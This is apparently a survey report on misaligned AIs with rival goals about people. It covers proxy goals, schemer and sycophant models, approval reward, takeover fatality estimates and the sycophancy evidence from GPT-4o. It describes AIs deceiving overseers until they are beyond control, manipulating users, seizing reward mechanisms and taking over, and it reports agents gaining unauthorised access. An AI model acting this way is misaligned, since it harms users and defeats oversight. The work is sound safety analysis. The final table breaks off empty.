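# Misaligned AIs with rival goals about people

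## What does it mean for AIs to have rival goals about people?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most writing about the danger of such systems concerns an AI that is indifferent to people and harms them because they are in its way, or because it has other uses for the land, energy and matter they depend on. A misaligned AI could also have a goal about people, meaning a goal whose fulfilment depends at least partly on the state they are in. For instance, it might want people to praise it or to be free of pain. Two powerful AIs with goals of this kind might want different things done with the same people.

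No published study has tested what would happen if misaligned AIs had rival goals about people. There is some evidence from current systems, and there is a general literature on AI goals and AI conflict, though most of it is about other kinds of goals.

### Misalignment and proxy goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) compares several slightly different definitions of misalignment. Some authors apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, others to unintended behaviour caused by a fault in an AI's objectives. On either definition, misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad notes that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would hardly threaten anyone. The AIs that matter for rivalry over people have unintended goals strong enough, and abilities great enough, to change how people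 live.

Saying that an AI "wants" something doesn't imply that it has feelings. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue calculated where each possible move might lead and chose moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. In that sense it aimed at checkmate, though it didn't desire checkmate the way a person desires food.

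One suspected source of unintended goals is the proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what the developers wanted that the AI comes to pursue for its own sake. Suppose a call centre manager wants customers' problems solved but has no easy way to measure that, and so pays staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. Some of them will learn to cut difficult callers off, finishing more calls while solving fewer problems. Developers face a similar difficulty in reinforcement learning, a central method of training. They give a system rewards that act as proxies for what people want, and, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain them.

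An AI system can come to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal instead of the goal itself. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When placed in environments with many keys, the agent kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such cases tell us much about advanced AI, because they come from very simple systems and a modern language model can explain why hoarding keys misses the point. This is a fair reply to the idea that a capable AI would misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker reply to the possibility that an AI understands what people meant and still pursues the objective they actually gave it.

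### Why arguments about AI conflict are usually about resources

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* illustrates the difference with Peelie, an imaginary robot whose only final goal is to peel as many oranges as possible. Peelie wants money only because it buys oranges and knives. It also has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even though it doesn't fear death, because it can't peel oranges while it is off.

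In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) built two theses on the distinction between final goals and the means of achieving them. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as survival, greater intelligence, better technology and resources, because these are useful for a wide range of goals.

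Even a harmless-looking goal can give an AI a motive to acquire resources. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built to play chess. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Taking resources before others do also gives an AI longer to use them and lets it keep others out.

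There is also no obvious point at which such an agent would have enough resources. Bostrom argues that, with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose, and self-reproducing space probes would make them easy to collect. An AI that cared only about one small region of space could still use the rest of the cosmos to build defences around it. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

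This reasoning implies that AIs can be rivals even if their goals are unrelated. A chess robot and an orange-peeling robot, for example, could compete for the same power station. In a passage collected in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, the researcher Katja Grace observes that an agent with an interest in controlling everything is in serious conflict with anyone else whose goals depend on resources. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes similar conflicts on a smaller scale among present-day agents. It traces them to objectives that clash over limited resources, such as appointment slots, or that conflict with a platform's rules.

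Researchers dispute how much the argument predicts. Thorstad objects that it infers what an agent will do from what would be useful to the agent. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but most people still would not rob a bank, because they also care about other things. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formally examined what an agent would choose if its final goals were drawn at random and it always took the option with the highest expected value according to those goals. Tarsney found "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But in many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

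Some evidence now comes from real systems. In August 2026, researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident involving more than 1,200 OpenAI agents. The agents had been given test tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to solve honestly. They set up an unauthorised message board and worked hard to get themselves better internet access. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents often reasoned about such improvements as generic capabilities that might help the group. This looks like the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot on a modest scale. It falls well short of giving the reason Thorstad asks for to expect agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

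Tarsney's result matters more when the goals are about people, because such goals change which resources are useful. For example, a good reputation is of little use to an AI whose goal is to count sand, but it may be more useful than a power station to an AI that wants human approval.

### Sharing materials and sharing people

In the resource argument, people are obstacles or raw material. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be a threat to an AI and are certainly physical resources. Two AIs that want resources may well compete for them, but resources are easy to share. The writer Scott Alexander, in a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Value handshakes*, imagines an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When they meet, they have good reasons not to fight. Either might lose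 everything, both would have to make weapons from resources they could have used for paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner might be too weak to face a third party. They can draw a border instead, and the paperclip AI then gives up only the paperclips it could have made from the metal on the other side.

Three imaginary AIs show how goals about people differ from goals about metal. The approval AI wants people to approve of it, the engagement AI wants people to keep interacting with it, and the contentment AI wants people to feel good. This report uses them throughout as simplified cases, not predictions. A real misaligned AI would more likely have a mixture of goals, as Karnofsky expects, and perhaps none that are easy to name. All three imaginary AIs want something from actual human beings. By contrast, an AI that wanted "digital representations of human approval", which Karnofsky lists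 as a possible unintended aim, could fill a warehouse of computers with them and have no further interest in people.

If the engagement AI and the contentment AI divide the world with a border, with half of its eight billion people on each side, the engagement AI may find that restless people come back to it most often, and keep its half restless. How this affects the contentment AI depends on its exact goal. If it wants as many contented people as possible, it has lost the use of four billion people, much as the paperclip AI lost the use of some metal. If it wants nobody to feel bad, every restless person across the border is a loss in itself, and extra land or computing power on its own side doesn't make up for that.

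People sometimes have rival goals about the same thing too. Deep ecologists value wild nature as it is, while animal welfarists object to the suffering of the animals in it. Giving the welfarists a second forest to look after does not help the animals in the first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses this pair to introduce the idea that groups with different values can both gain by cooperating, so a dispute of this kind need not be hopeless, though it may be harder to settle than most. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different deities, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie's and Bob's values seem similar, but each probably has more to gain from a bargain with Claudia than with the other, because no single act of worship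 serves both deities.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an example of people whose different moral views are compatible. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom could agree on a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Similarly, the approval AI and the contentment AI might agree on a society of contented people who approve of the AI that looks after them. Two AIs' goals are therefore not necessarily incompatible just because they concern the same people.

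Where the goals do clash, the conflict differs from one over metal partly because people are scarce. Probes could bring back matter from other stars, but as far as anyone knows no humans live there, so an AI that loses ground on Earth cannot make it up elsewhere. The exception is an AI that would accept substitutes, such as simulations or newly made human-like beings. Bostrom mentions simulated lives and civilisations among the things a superintelligence could make with surplus resources, and an AI content with those could make more as long as it had enough computers.

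People are also not interchangeable in the way that tonnes of iron are. An AI that wants approval might want it from the specific people who used to rate its answers, in which case no amount of approval from strangers would be a substitute.

Unlike paperclips, people can change their minds. Someone who approves of an AI today may think differently next month, whether or not a rival encourages it. The contentment AI would have to care about what the people on its side read and whom they talk to, and the engagement AI could undo its work without taking any territory, by starting conversations across the border.

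The contentment AI and its rival would still compete for ordinary resources such as electricity, buildings and computing power. Their goals about people give them another thing to disagree about, and that disagreement may remain even when there is plenty of everything else.

### Having such goals, opposing each other, and fighting

An AI could care about human approval without going to war with other AIs over humanity. The two ideas are easy to conflate, but three questions separate them, and each needs its own evidence.

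Whether misaligned AIs would have goals about people depends mostly on what training does to them. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI could want human approval or want to count grains of sand, but the thesis doesn't show which is more likely. A chatbot that flatters its users doesn't settle the question either, since flattery could be a habit, a means to something else, or a sign that the system wants approval for its own sake.

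Two AIs' goals are opposed when fulfilling one makes the other AI worse off even though resources are plentiful. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the parties' objectives in most real strategic situations are neither identical nor completely opposed. There is no obvious reason for goals about people to be an exception. Karnofsky points out that AIs from different developers might end up with much the same aims because their makers used the same methods. Two AIs that want people to be content would then be natural allies. But if two AIs each want to be the one that people admire, that shared goal could make them rivals.

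AIs with opposed goals might stay at peace permanently. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have had. It is unclear why intelligent agents would ever end up with such an outcome, and disliking each other's plans does not explain it. Karnofsky suggests that AIs with different aims might first cooperate against humanity and then divide the world, either by fighting over it or by making a deal. Even the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, which do not object to each other's products, might go to war over metal if neither could rely on the other to respect the border.

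## Why might a misaligned AI care what happens to people?

Developers use people's reactions to decide which of an AI's behaviours to strengthen. The AI's goals therefore form in an environment that includes people and their thoughts and feelings, much as animal drives evolved in one that included food and predators. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to give an AI a lasting goal about people. Their probability estimates are personal judgements, since nobody can measure the goals of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

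### From ratings to goals

Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) describes training as a search. Developers start with a neural network whose connections have random strengths, give it a task and score the result. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the connections slightly, in whatever direction would have raised the score. After millions or billions of rounds, the developers have a model that scores well on tasks like the ones it practised. When a task has no simple right answer, such as designing a drug or managing someone's savings, people can score the model's actions by how useful they seem.

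*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its analysis on a widely used version of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a sample of the AI's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. During training, the second model may therefore score the AI's outputs more often than people do.

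An AI trained on human feedback is rewarded for looking good to people. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues recount, researchers used human feedback to train an AI to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the human supervisors, so they rewarded it. Training strengthened this behaviour because of its effect on what people believed, even if the AI had no desire to impress anyone. An AI able to reason about people's beliefs could learn to aim at that effect.

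Ngo and colleagues say an AI has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured outcome. As a rule of thumb, they expect that, other things being equal, an AI is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. A misaligned goal could correlate with reward because raters keep making the same mistake. If they often reward answers on the basis of false beliefs, being convincing gets more reward than being truthful, and the AI may come to want to convince people in general. The AI could also learn a goal about the feedback mechanism itself, such as having the supervisor record a high number. Or reward might happen to correlate with some feature of the tasks. For instance, many tasks require resources, so an AI might come to want resources for their own sake.

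Of these, only the wish to convince people is clearly a goal about people. An AI that wants a high number in a file no longer needs people once it controls the file. An AI that wants resources would again be competing for metal and power stations. But a chance correlation could also lead an AI to care about some aspect of people's condition. As a hypothetical example, if calm customers tend to give high ratings, an AI might learn to want customers to be calm, which would make it something like the contentment AI.

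A goal about a few raters would not have much effect on the rest of humanity, but Ngo and colleagues give reasons to expect goals to widen. Humans evolved to seek approval from the people around them, and many now seek it from strangers across the world or from later generations, using means their ancestors never had, such as social media. Training may also favour goals that are simple to represent. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French, perhaps because "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". Similarly, "people approve" may be simpler than "the contractors rating this conversation approve". That last step extrapolates from their example, but rivalry over humanity at large depends on something like it, because two AIs that each cared only about their own raters would have little reason to conflict.

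Advanced AIs might also have no goals in this sense. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much existing networks plan towards goals, and argue only that networks will do so more over time. Cotra reports that optimists expect models to act largely from habit, or to have goals limited to a particular task.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

If an AI has goals, people can't work out what those goals are just from having rated its work highly throughout training. Cotra explains why by imagining an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't see CVs or call referees, so has to rely on interviews and work trials. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short run or satisfies the letter of the instructions.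 The rest are schemers, who want the company's money and power for their own purposes. All three types can do well on any test an eight-year-old can devise.

In the analogy, the child stands for the people training a powerful model. A saint model has the goals its developers wanted. A sycophant model pursues human approval literally and single-mindedly, so it closely resembles the approval AI. Cotra's examples include a financial adviser that puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly produce the cure. A journalism model that earns approval when many people read its articles might invent outrageous stories to keep them reading, as the engagement AI would. The developers could penalise such behaviour once they discovered it, but Cotra thinks it very unclear whether that would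 turn the sycophant into a saint or teach it to hide what it does.

A schemer model arises less directly. Cotra imagines a model that learns to design drugs. Early in training, a better grasp of chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs and so to higher ratings, and the model comes to want that understanding for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to realise that it is an AI in training and that its developers hoped it would want to make useful drugs. It still wants to understand physics, and one day to run huge particle colliders. If it showed this, further training might remove the desire. So it behaves exactly as a saint would until people can no longer control it.

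These types classify models by why they please their raters, not by whether they care about people. A saint cares about people and is not misaligned. The schemer in Cotra's example cares about physics, but a schemer's hidden goal could also be about people. For example, it might want humanity to be calm, and tolerate agitated users until it had the power to calm everyone.

Nobody knows how to predict which type training would produce. Cotra compares this to a problem in image recognition. If researchers train a network on pictures in which every object of a certain kind is red, it will probably learn to identify those objects by colour, whereas people would go by shape. Both rules fit the pictures perfectly, but the colour rule is for some reason easier for training to reach. The pessimists in Cotra's account think schemers are the easiest type to reach. If they are right, many misaligned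 AIs may have pleased people for years without caring about their approval.

### Caring about happiness and being good at producing it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, draws a distinction more directly relevant to rivalry over people, between an AI that cares about making people happy and one that is merely good at it. In his example, both AIs tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training. The first AI's idea of happiness differs from the human one in ways that don't show while it is weak. Given enough power, it locks everyone in a cell and fills them with opiates. The second AI's kind behaviour came from a balance of other desires, such as desires for energy and memory, which happened to favour jokes and flowers in the training environment. Once it is powerful enough, it pursues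 energy and memory, and human happiness hardly features in its plans.

Only the AI that cares about happiness has a goal about people, even if it badly misunderstands happiness. Two AIs that are merely good at making people happy could still fight, but they would fight over energy and memory, which the standard arguments about resources cover.

Soares compares an AI that is merely good at making people happy to humans shaped by evolution. Natural selection favoured primates that left many descendants, but the primates never had the idea of leaving many descendants. They wanted things like food and sex, and when one species became clever enough, it invented condoms. It hadn't misunderstood a goal of spreading its genes, because it had never had that goal. Similarly, an AI rewarded for people's happiness could fail to acquire any goal of making people happy, even a distorted one.

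The distinction also affects what developers would have to fix. They would need to correct the concept of happiness held by the AI that cares about it, including in extreme cases that the AI can reach and they cannot. The other AI would first have to be made to care about one thing in particular. A better understanding of what people mean by happiness would not solve either problem.

Soares adds that the list isn't exhaustive and that the two faults can occur together. An AI might spend most of the universe on energy and memory and a small part of it on drugged, roughly human creatures. Karnofsky expects real AIs to want something close to that sort of mixture. How hard such an AI would fight over people would depend on their share of the mixture.

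### Approval as a human motive

Humans are the best-known example of minds that came to want approval for its own sake. Steven Byrnes (2025) explains this in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* by treating the brain as a reinforcement learning system. Its built-in reward function makes pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good. Another part of that function, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward, makes other people's good opinion feel good. If you are talking to Zoe and she seems pleased with you, you feel pleased. The effect then spreads to times when you only imagine what Zoe would think, which is why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes suspects that Approval Reward fires thousands of times a day in most people.

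Ordinary reinforcement learning would not have the same effect, according to Byrnes. Suppose you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following rules. Byrnes expects the robot to want you to notice it following them, rather than to take pride in following them, and to deceive you without scruple. If you pressed the button in plain view, the robot would probably come to want the button pressed, and sooner or later it would seize the button. The effect differs because most reward functions in AI research respond to outward behaviour, while the one in the human brain can also respond to a person's own thoughts and plans.

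"Wanting approval" can therefore describe two different motives. Someone with the human motive cares what Zoe would think even of something she will never find out about. The robot cares only about what its owner notices, so it would be satisfied if its owner were deceived. If Byrnes is right, training an AI on ratings alone would tend to produce the robot's motive, and the approval AI would respect the people whose approval it wanted no more than the robot respects its owner.

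Byrnes thinks that whether future AIs would share the human motive depends on how developers build them. Large language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, so they already behave to some extent as if they had it. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. AIs that get their abilities chiefly from reinforcement learning would lack the motive unless programmers put it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. AIs that fit the theoretical model of a rational agent maximising a fixed utility function could not have it.

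Byrnes expects the most powerful AIs to be reinforcement learners, and he doesn't judge the case of language models because he thinks they won't reach human-level general intelligence. This leaves out the systems for which the question is most urgent, since the strongest AIs in use today are built on language models. These AIs are trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so they may end up with a blend of the two motives.

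An AI with the human motive might still not want real people's approval. One of Byrnes's readers described replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they had chosen. The reader soon began to feel proud of doing selfish things, which had almost never happened before. This is only an anecdote, but an AI that can edit its own mind could presumably make the same change much more thoroughly. Byrnes has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work as intended in such an AI.

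### Would the goal survive reflection?

An AI that could examine and change its own goals might not keep the ones that training gave it. Byrnes thinks this too depends on whether the AI has something like Approval Reward. Without it, an AI that wants something to happen next week has a reason to keep wanting it until then, because keeping the desire makes the outcome more likely. Reflection would make such an AI better at getting what it already wants and change little else. Humans are different because many of their deeper desires are about what sort of person to be, and those desires mostly come from imagining what their friends and heroes would admire. People do overturn their own desires on reflection, and Byrnes expects an AI with a similar drive to do the same, perhaps to a greater extent.

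A crude, robot-like wish for approval may be more durable than a human one. It might also survive alongside stronger desires. An AI with two desires could satisfy one more fully by dropping the other, but Byrnes tentatively expects it to keep both. Suppose its satisfaction is log X + log Y, where X and Y are the resources it spends on each desire. Because of the logarithms, each additional unit adds less than the one before, so the AI does best by splitting its resources evenly and has no reason to drop either desire. If the first desire is about people and has only a hundredth of the weight of the second, the sum becomes 0.01 log X + log Y, and the AI permanently spends about 1% of its resources on people. Without diminishing returns, its satisfaction is 0.01X + Y, and it spends everything on the second desire. Whether a weak desire about people has any effect can therefore depend on its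 form as much as its strength.

A goal can also drift without the AI deciding to change it. An AI that learned what approval is from people typing ratings would one day have to decide whether a simulated person's approval counts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes treats extending a concept to unfamiliar cases like this as one of the main dangers if developers at some point stop adjusting an AI's desires to fit its rewards. If they never stop, the main danger is that the AI finds unintended ways to score well. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful. He accepts that people would find it harder to predict how an alien motive will apply to a new case, but takes some comfort from how well existing AI systems already handle situations outside their training.

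### The dispute over slight caring

Even a very weak concern for people could matter a great deal, because keeping them alive would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI with no such concern would kill people both for the resources they depend on and to get rid of a species that had just built one superintelligence and might build another. Soares responded to the suggestion that an AI would care at least a tiny bit by arguing that making it care even that much is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

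Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected in a long comment. Christiano guessed that letting people die would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion, or even one in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from not slowing its industrial growth to keep the Earth habitable, and the delay would probably be closer to a month than a year. The gain would be so small that even the slightest preference for people to live, or for them to die, would outweigh it. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on any number of causes, from protecting the environment to respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. An AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and it would have many possible reasons to care "one way or the other" about the civilisation that made it. Christiano could see putting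 the chance of some such concern as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Soares admitted to not having thought much about the question, but conceded that an AI was "moderately likely" to care a little about something resembling humans. Soares did not count it as sparing humanity, however, if the AI built an improved replica instead. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might well alter it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals, and the result would no longer be nature as they found it.

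The argument continued under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), and turned to how common kindness is. Christiano pointed out that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, had put this down to about ten peculiarities of human evolution, such as the need to trade favours, and thought machine learning was very unlikely to reproduce the result. Christiano replied that if ten unrelated things each made humans somewhat kinder, other kinds of mind would probably have some kindness-producing features of their own. AIs, for instance, learn by imitating people who are known to be kind, and being kind to people serves them well during training. Christiano did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were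 not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI after it becomes clever, and could train the kindness out. But this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

Soares argued that there are a great many ways to care about weaker beings, and that most of them, taken to extremes, would not leave people alive and well. But the exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than simply kill them, as Soares had expected. Christiano had never claimed that an AI's concern would be benevolent, and thought it quite plausible that an AI would care about people in ways that conflict with what they want for themselves.

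By the end, the two disagreed little about whether an AI might have some concern with human-like things. They disagreed more about whether that concern would extend to the people who actually exist, and rivalry over people depends on that too. An AI that cared only slightly about people would also have little reason to fight over them. If it used a billionth of its resources on people, it might feed and house them all, but it would not risk a war with another AI over how they lived.

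### Putting numbers on it

Ryan Greenblatt has made some of the most detailed estimates, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. All the estimates are for cases where misaligned AIs have already taken over.

| If misaligned AIs take over, the chance that... | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| they have at least a small motive to keep people alive | about 85% |
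| they have a large motive to keep people alive (more than one part in a thousand) | about 30% |
| an active wish to kill or remake people leads to many deaths | about 8% |
| an active wish to kill or remake people leads to extinction | about 4% |

The 85% includes AIs that would keep people alive because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it, so it is not an estimate of how likely an AI is to care about people for their own sake. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or because several AIs are in an industrial race. That leaves around a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Counting every cause of death, Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die after a takeover and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

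One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, much lower than Greenblatt's figure. The reader gave only 1% to concern for people that came from training, and most of the rest to dealings with aliens. To illustrate such concern, the reader imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to people and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing all eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars. It would slow its expansion to keep them alive, but it would never give them a star. The reader thought it far more likely that any interest in people left over from training would lead an AI to run crude simulated humans that praised it around the clock.

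The 8% and 4% figures are the most relevant to rival goals, because Greenblatt's definition of death includes changing people so much, without their consent, that they become extremely different. Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. Greenblatt accepts that an AI might get a wish like this from training, where people are highly salient, but considers it unlikely. An AI that reflected on it would probably endorse "something less specific" than a concern with the state of people now alive. For example, an AI that began by wanting its raters' approval might decide that it valued approval in general and that newly made minds could supply more of it.

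Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had taken a similar view in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Habryka doubted that kindness to existing beings would survive thorough reflection by an AI, or even by Habryka. Habryka saw no lasting reason to favour whatever was alive in 2022 over better minds that could exist instead. Christiano did not believe that people would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings, given enough time to think. Another commenter argued that minds steer their own reflection, so an AI with a trace of kindness would avoid any line of thought that would lead to something it found horrifying. Habryka answered that the process need not feel horrifying to the AI. Some people reason their way to moral views that appal others and are comfortable with them.

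That discussion was about kindness, and a wish for approval may behave differently. If Byrnes is right that AIs without a human-like approval drive change little when they reflect, the wish would stay as specific as training had made it, and Greenblatt's reason would be much weaker. But training may never have made the wish specific. Every rater was a living human, so an AI could not learn from the ratings to distinguish concern with people now alive from concern with human-like minds in general. Greenblatt's conclusion could then hold even if reflection changed nothing, but that would depend on which concern training happened to produce, and nobody knows how to predict that.

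An AI with a less specific goal might not leave living people alone either. If it wanted approving minds of any kind, it might start with the eight billion people already alive, since they would be the only human minds in existence just after a takeover. The 8% and 4% also don't cover every AI with a strong goal about people. An AI that wanted people alive and talking to it would make them more likely to survive, and would belong among the 30% with a large motive to keep them alive. Greenblatt does not estimate how many of that 30% would also have firm views about how people should live.

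## What do present AI systems show about such goals?

Training AI models on people's reactions leads them to flatter people, and in experiments it has also led them to manipulate people. It is much harder to tell whether a model that does this has any goal involving those people.

A habit of agreeing can be distinguished from a desire for approval when agreeing no longer wins approval. If a user says they respect people who argue with them, a chatbot with only the habit will keep agreeing, while one that wants the user's approval will start to argue. This follows from Ngo and colleagues' definition of a goal, which is based on predicting outcomes. Few experiments have tested the difference this cleanly, so most of the evidence fits both explanations.

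### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially judged that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. In some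 cases the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the usual name for this kind of flattery and excessive agreement. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal also used in its training.

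In this small real case, two measures of people's reactions gave different results. Users in the trial liked a model that turned out to reinforce some people's negative emotions. The approval AI would count that as a success and the contentment AI as a failure. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would still reward the model for how people react, though flattery may be a less reliable way to get the reward.

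Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which would be a goal. OpenAI's explanation, that training made agreeable answers more likely, doesn't require one. Before restoring the old version, OpenAI also reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with each conversation. That makes the sycophancy look like a habit that instructions could override. But a model that wanted approval might also have obeyed, if it took the new instructions as a sign of what people would now approve of.

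### Measuring sycophancy

According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Researchers still find a lot of sycophancy, though the amount depends heavily on the model and the test.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares two openly available models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, on 300 philosophical questions. In each question the user states an opinion, and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. Because Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A, the researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the answers. A model that ignored the user and always chose option A would therefore agree with the user half the time. Gemma agreed 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

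The researchers also measured how strongly each model leaned towards agreeing with the user, using the formula log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer), where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. A result of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and about 1.1 means the matching answer is three times as likely. They then tried to lower this number by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity. Ready-made patterns linked to particular personas worked about as well as patterns designed to target sycophancy. This fits the idea that the model agrees with users as part of a character it plays, more than from a separate drive to be liked, but it is weak evidence either way.

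Models also back down when the user hasn't suggested a different answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven tasks with only the question "are you sure?", and that the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average. This would be an odd way for an AI to seek approval, because the user has hinted at doubt without naming a preferred answer, and most people who ask the question presumably want the right one. A reflex of giving way is a simpler explanation.

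Measured sycophancy also changes substantially when the user phrases a view as a question instead of an assertion. Researchers typically have another AI score the responses without checking whether people would also consider them sycophantic. Newer tests that go beyond factual questions include ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model will go to protect a user's self-image, and SYCON Bench, which measures how soon a model changes position under repeated pressure. A high score on any of these tests could reflect a habit rather than a goal.

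### A model built to please its grader

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents.

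This is better evidence of a goal than anything in the GPT-4o episode. A habit of putting chocolate in recipes would not by itself lead a model to exploit a different bias. The model seems to have combined an aim with its beliefs about what would serve that aim. The researchers also challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them the objective, and three discovered it. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.

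The researchers gave the model this objective themselves, so the experiment shows that a language model can have such a goal, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The goal also isn't strictly about people, because a reward model is software and its score doesn't depend on anyone enjoying the chocolate.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. This is an interpretation of recent evidence, and the behavior could have other explanations. If Christiano is right, a high score may be the most common unintended goal, and two AIs could both have this goal without disagreeing about how people should live.

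### Learning which users to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what might happen if developers trained chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, training made the chatbot more likely to answer as it had in the conversations users liked, and less likely to answer as it had in those they disliked. The updated chatbot then talked to more users.

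| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
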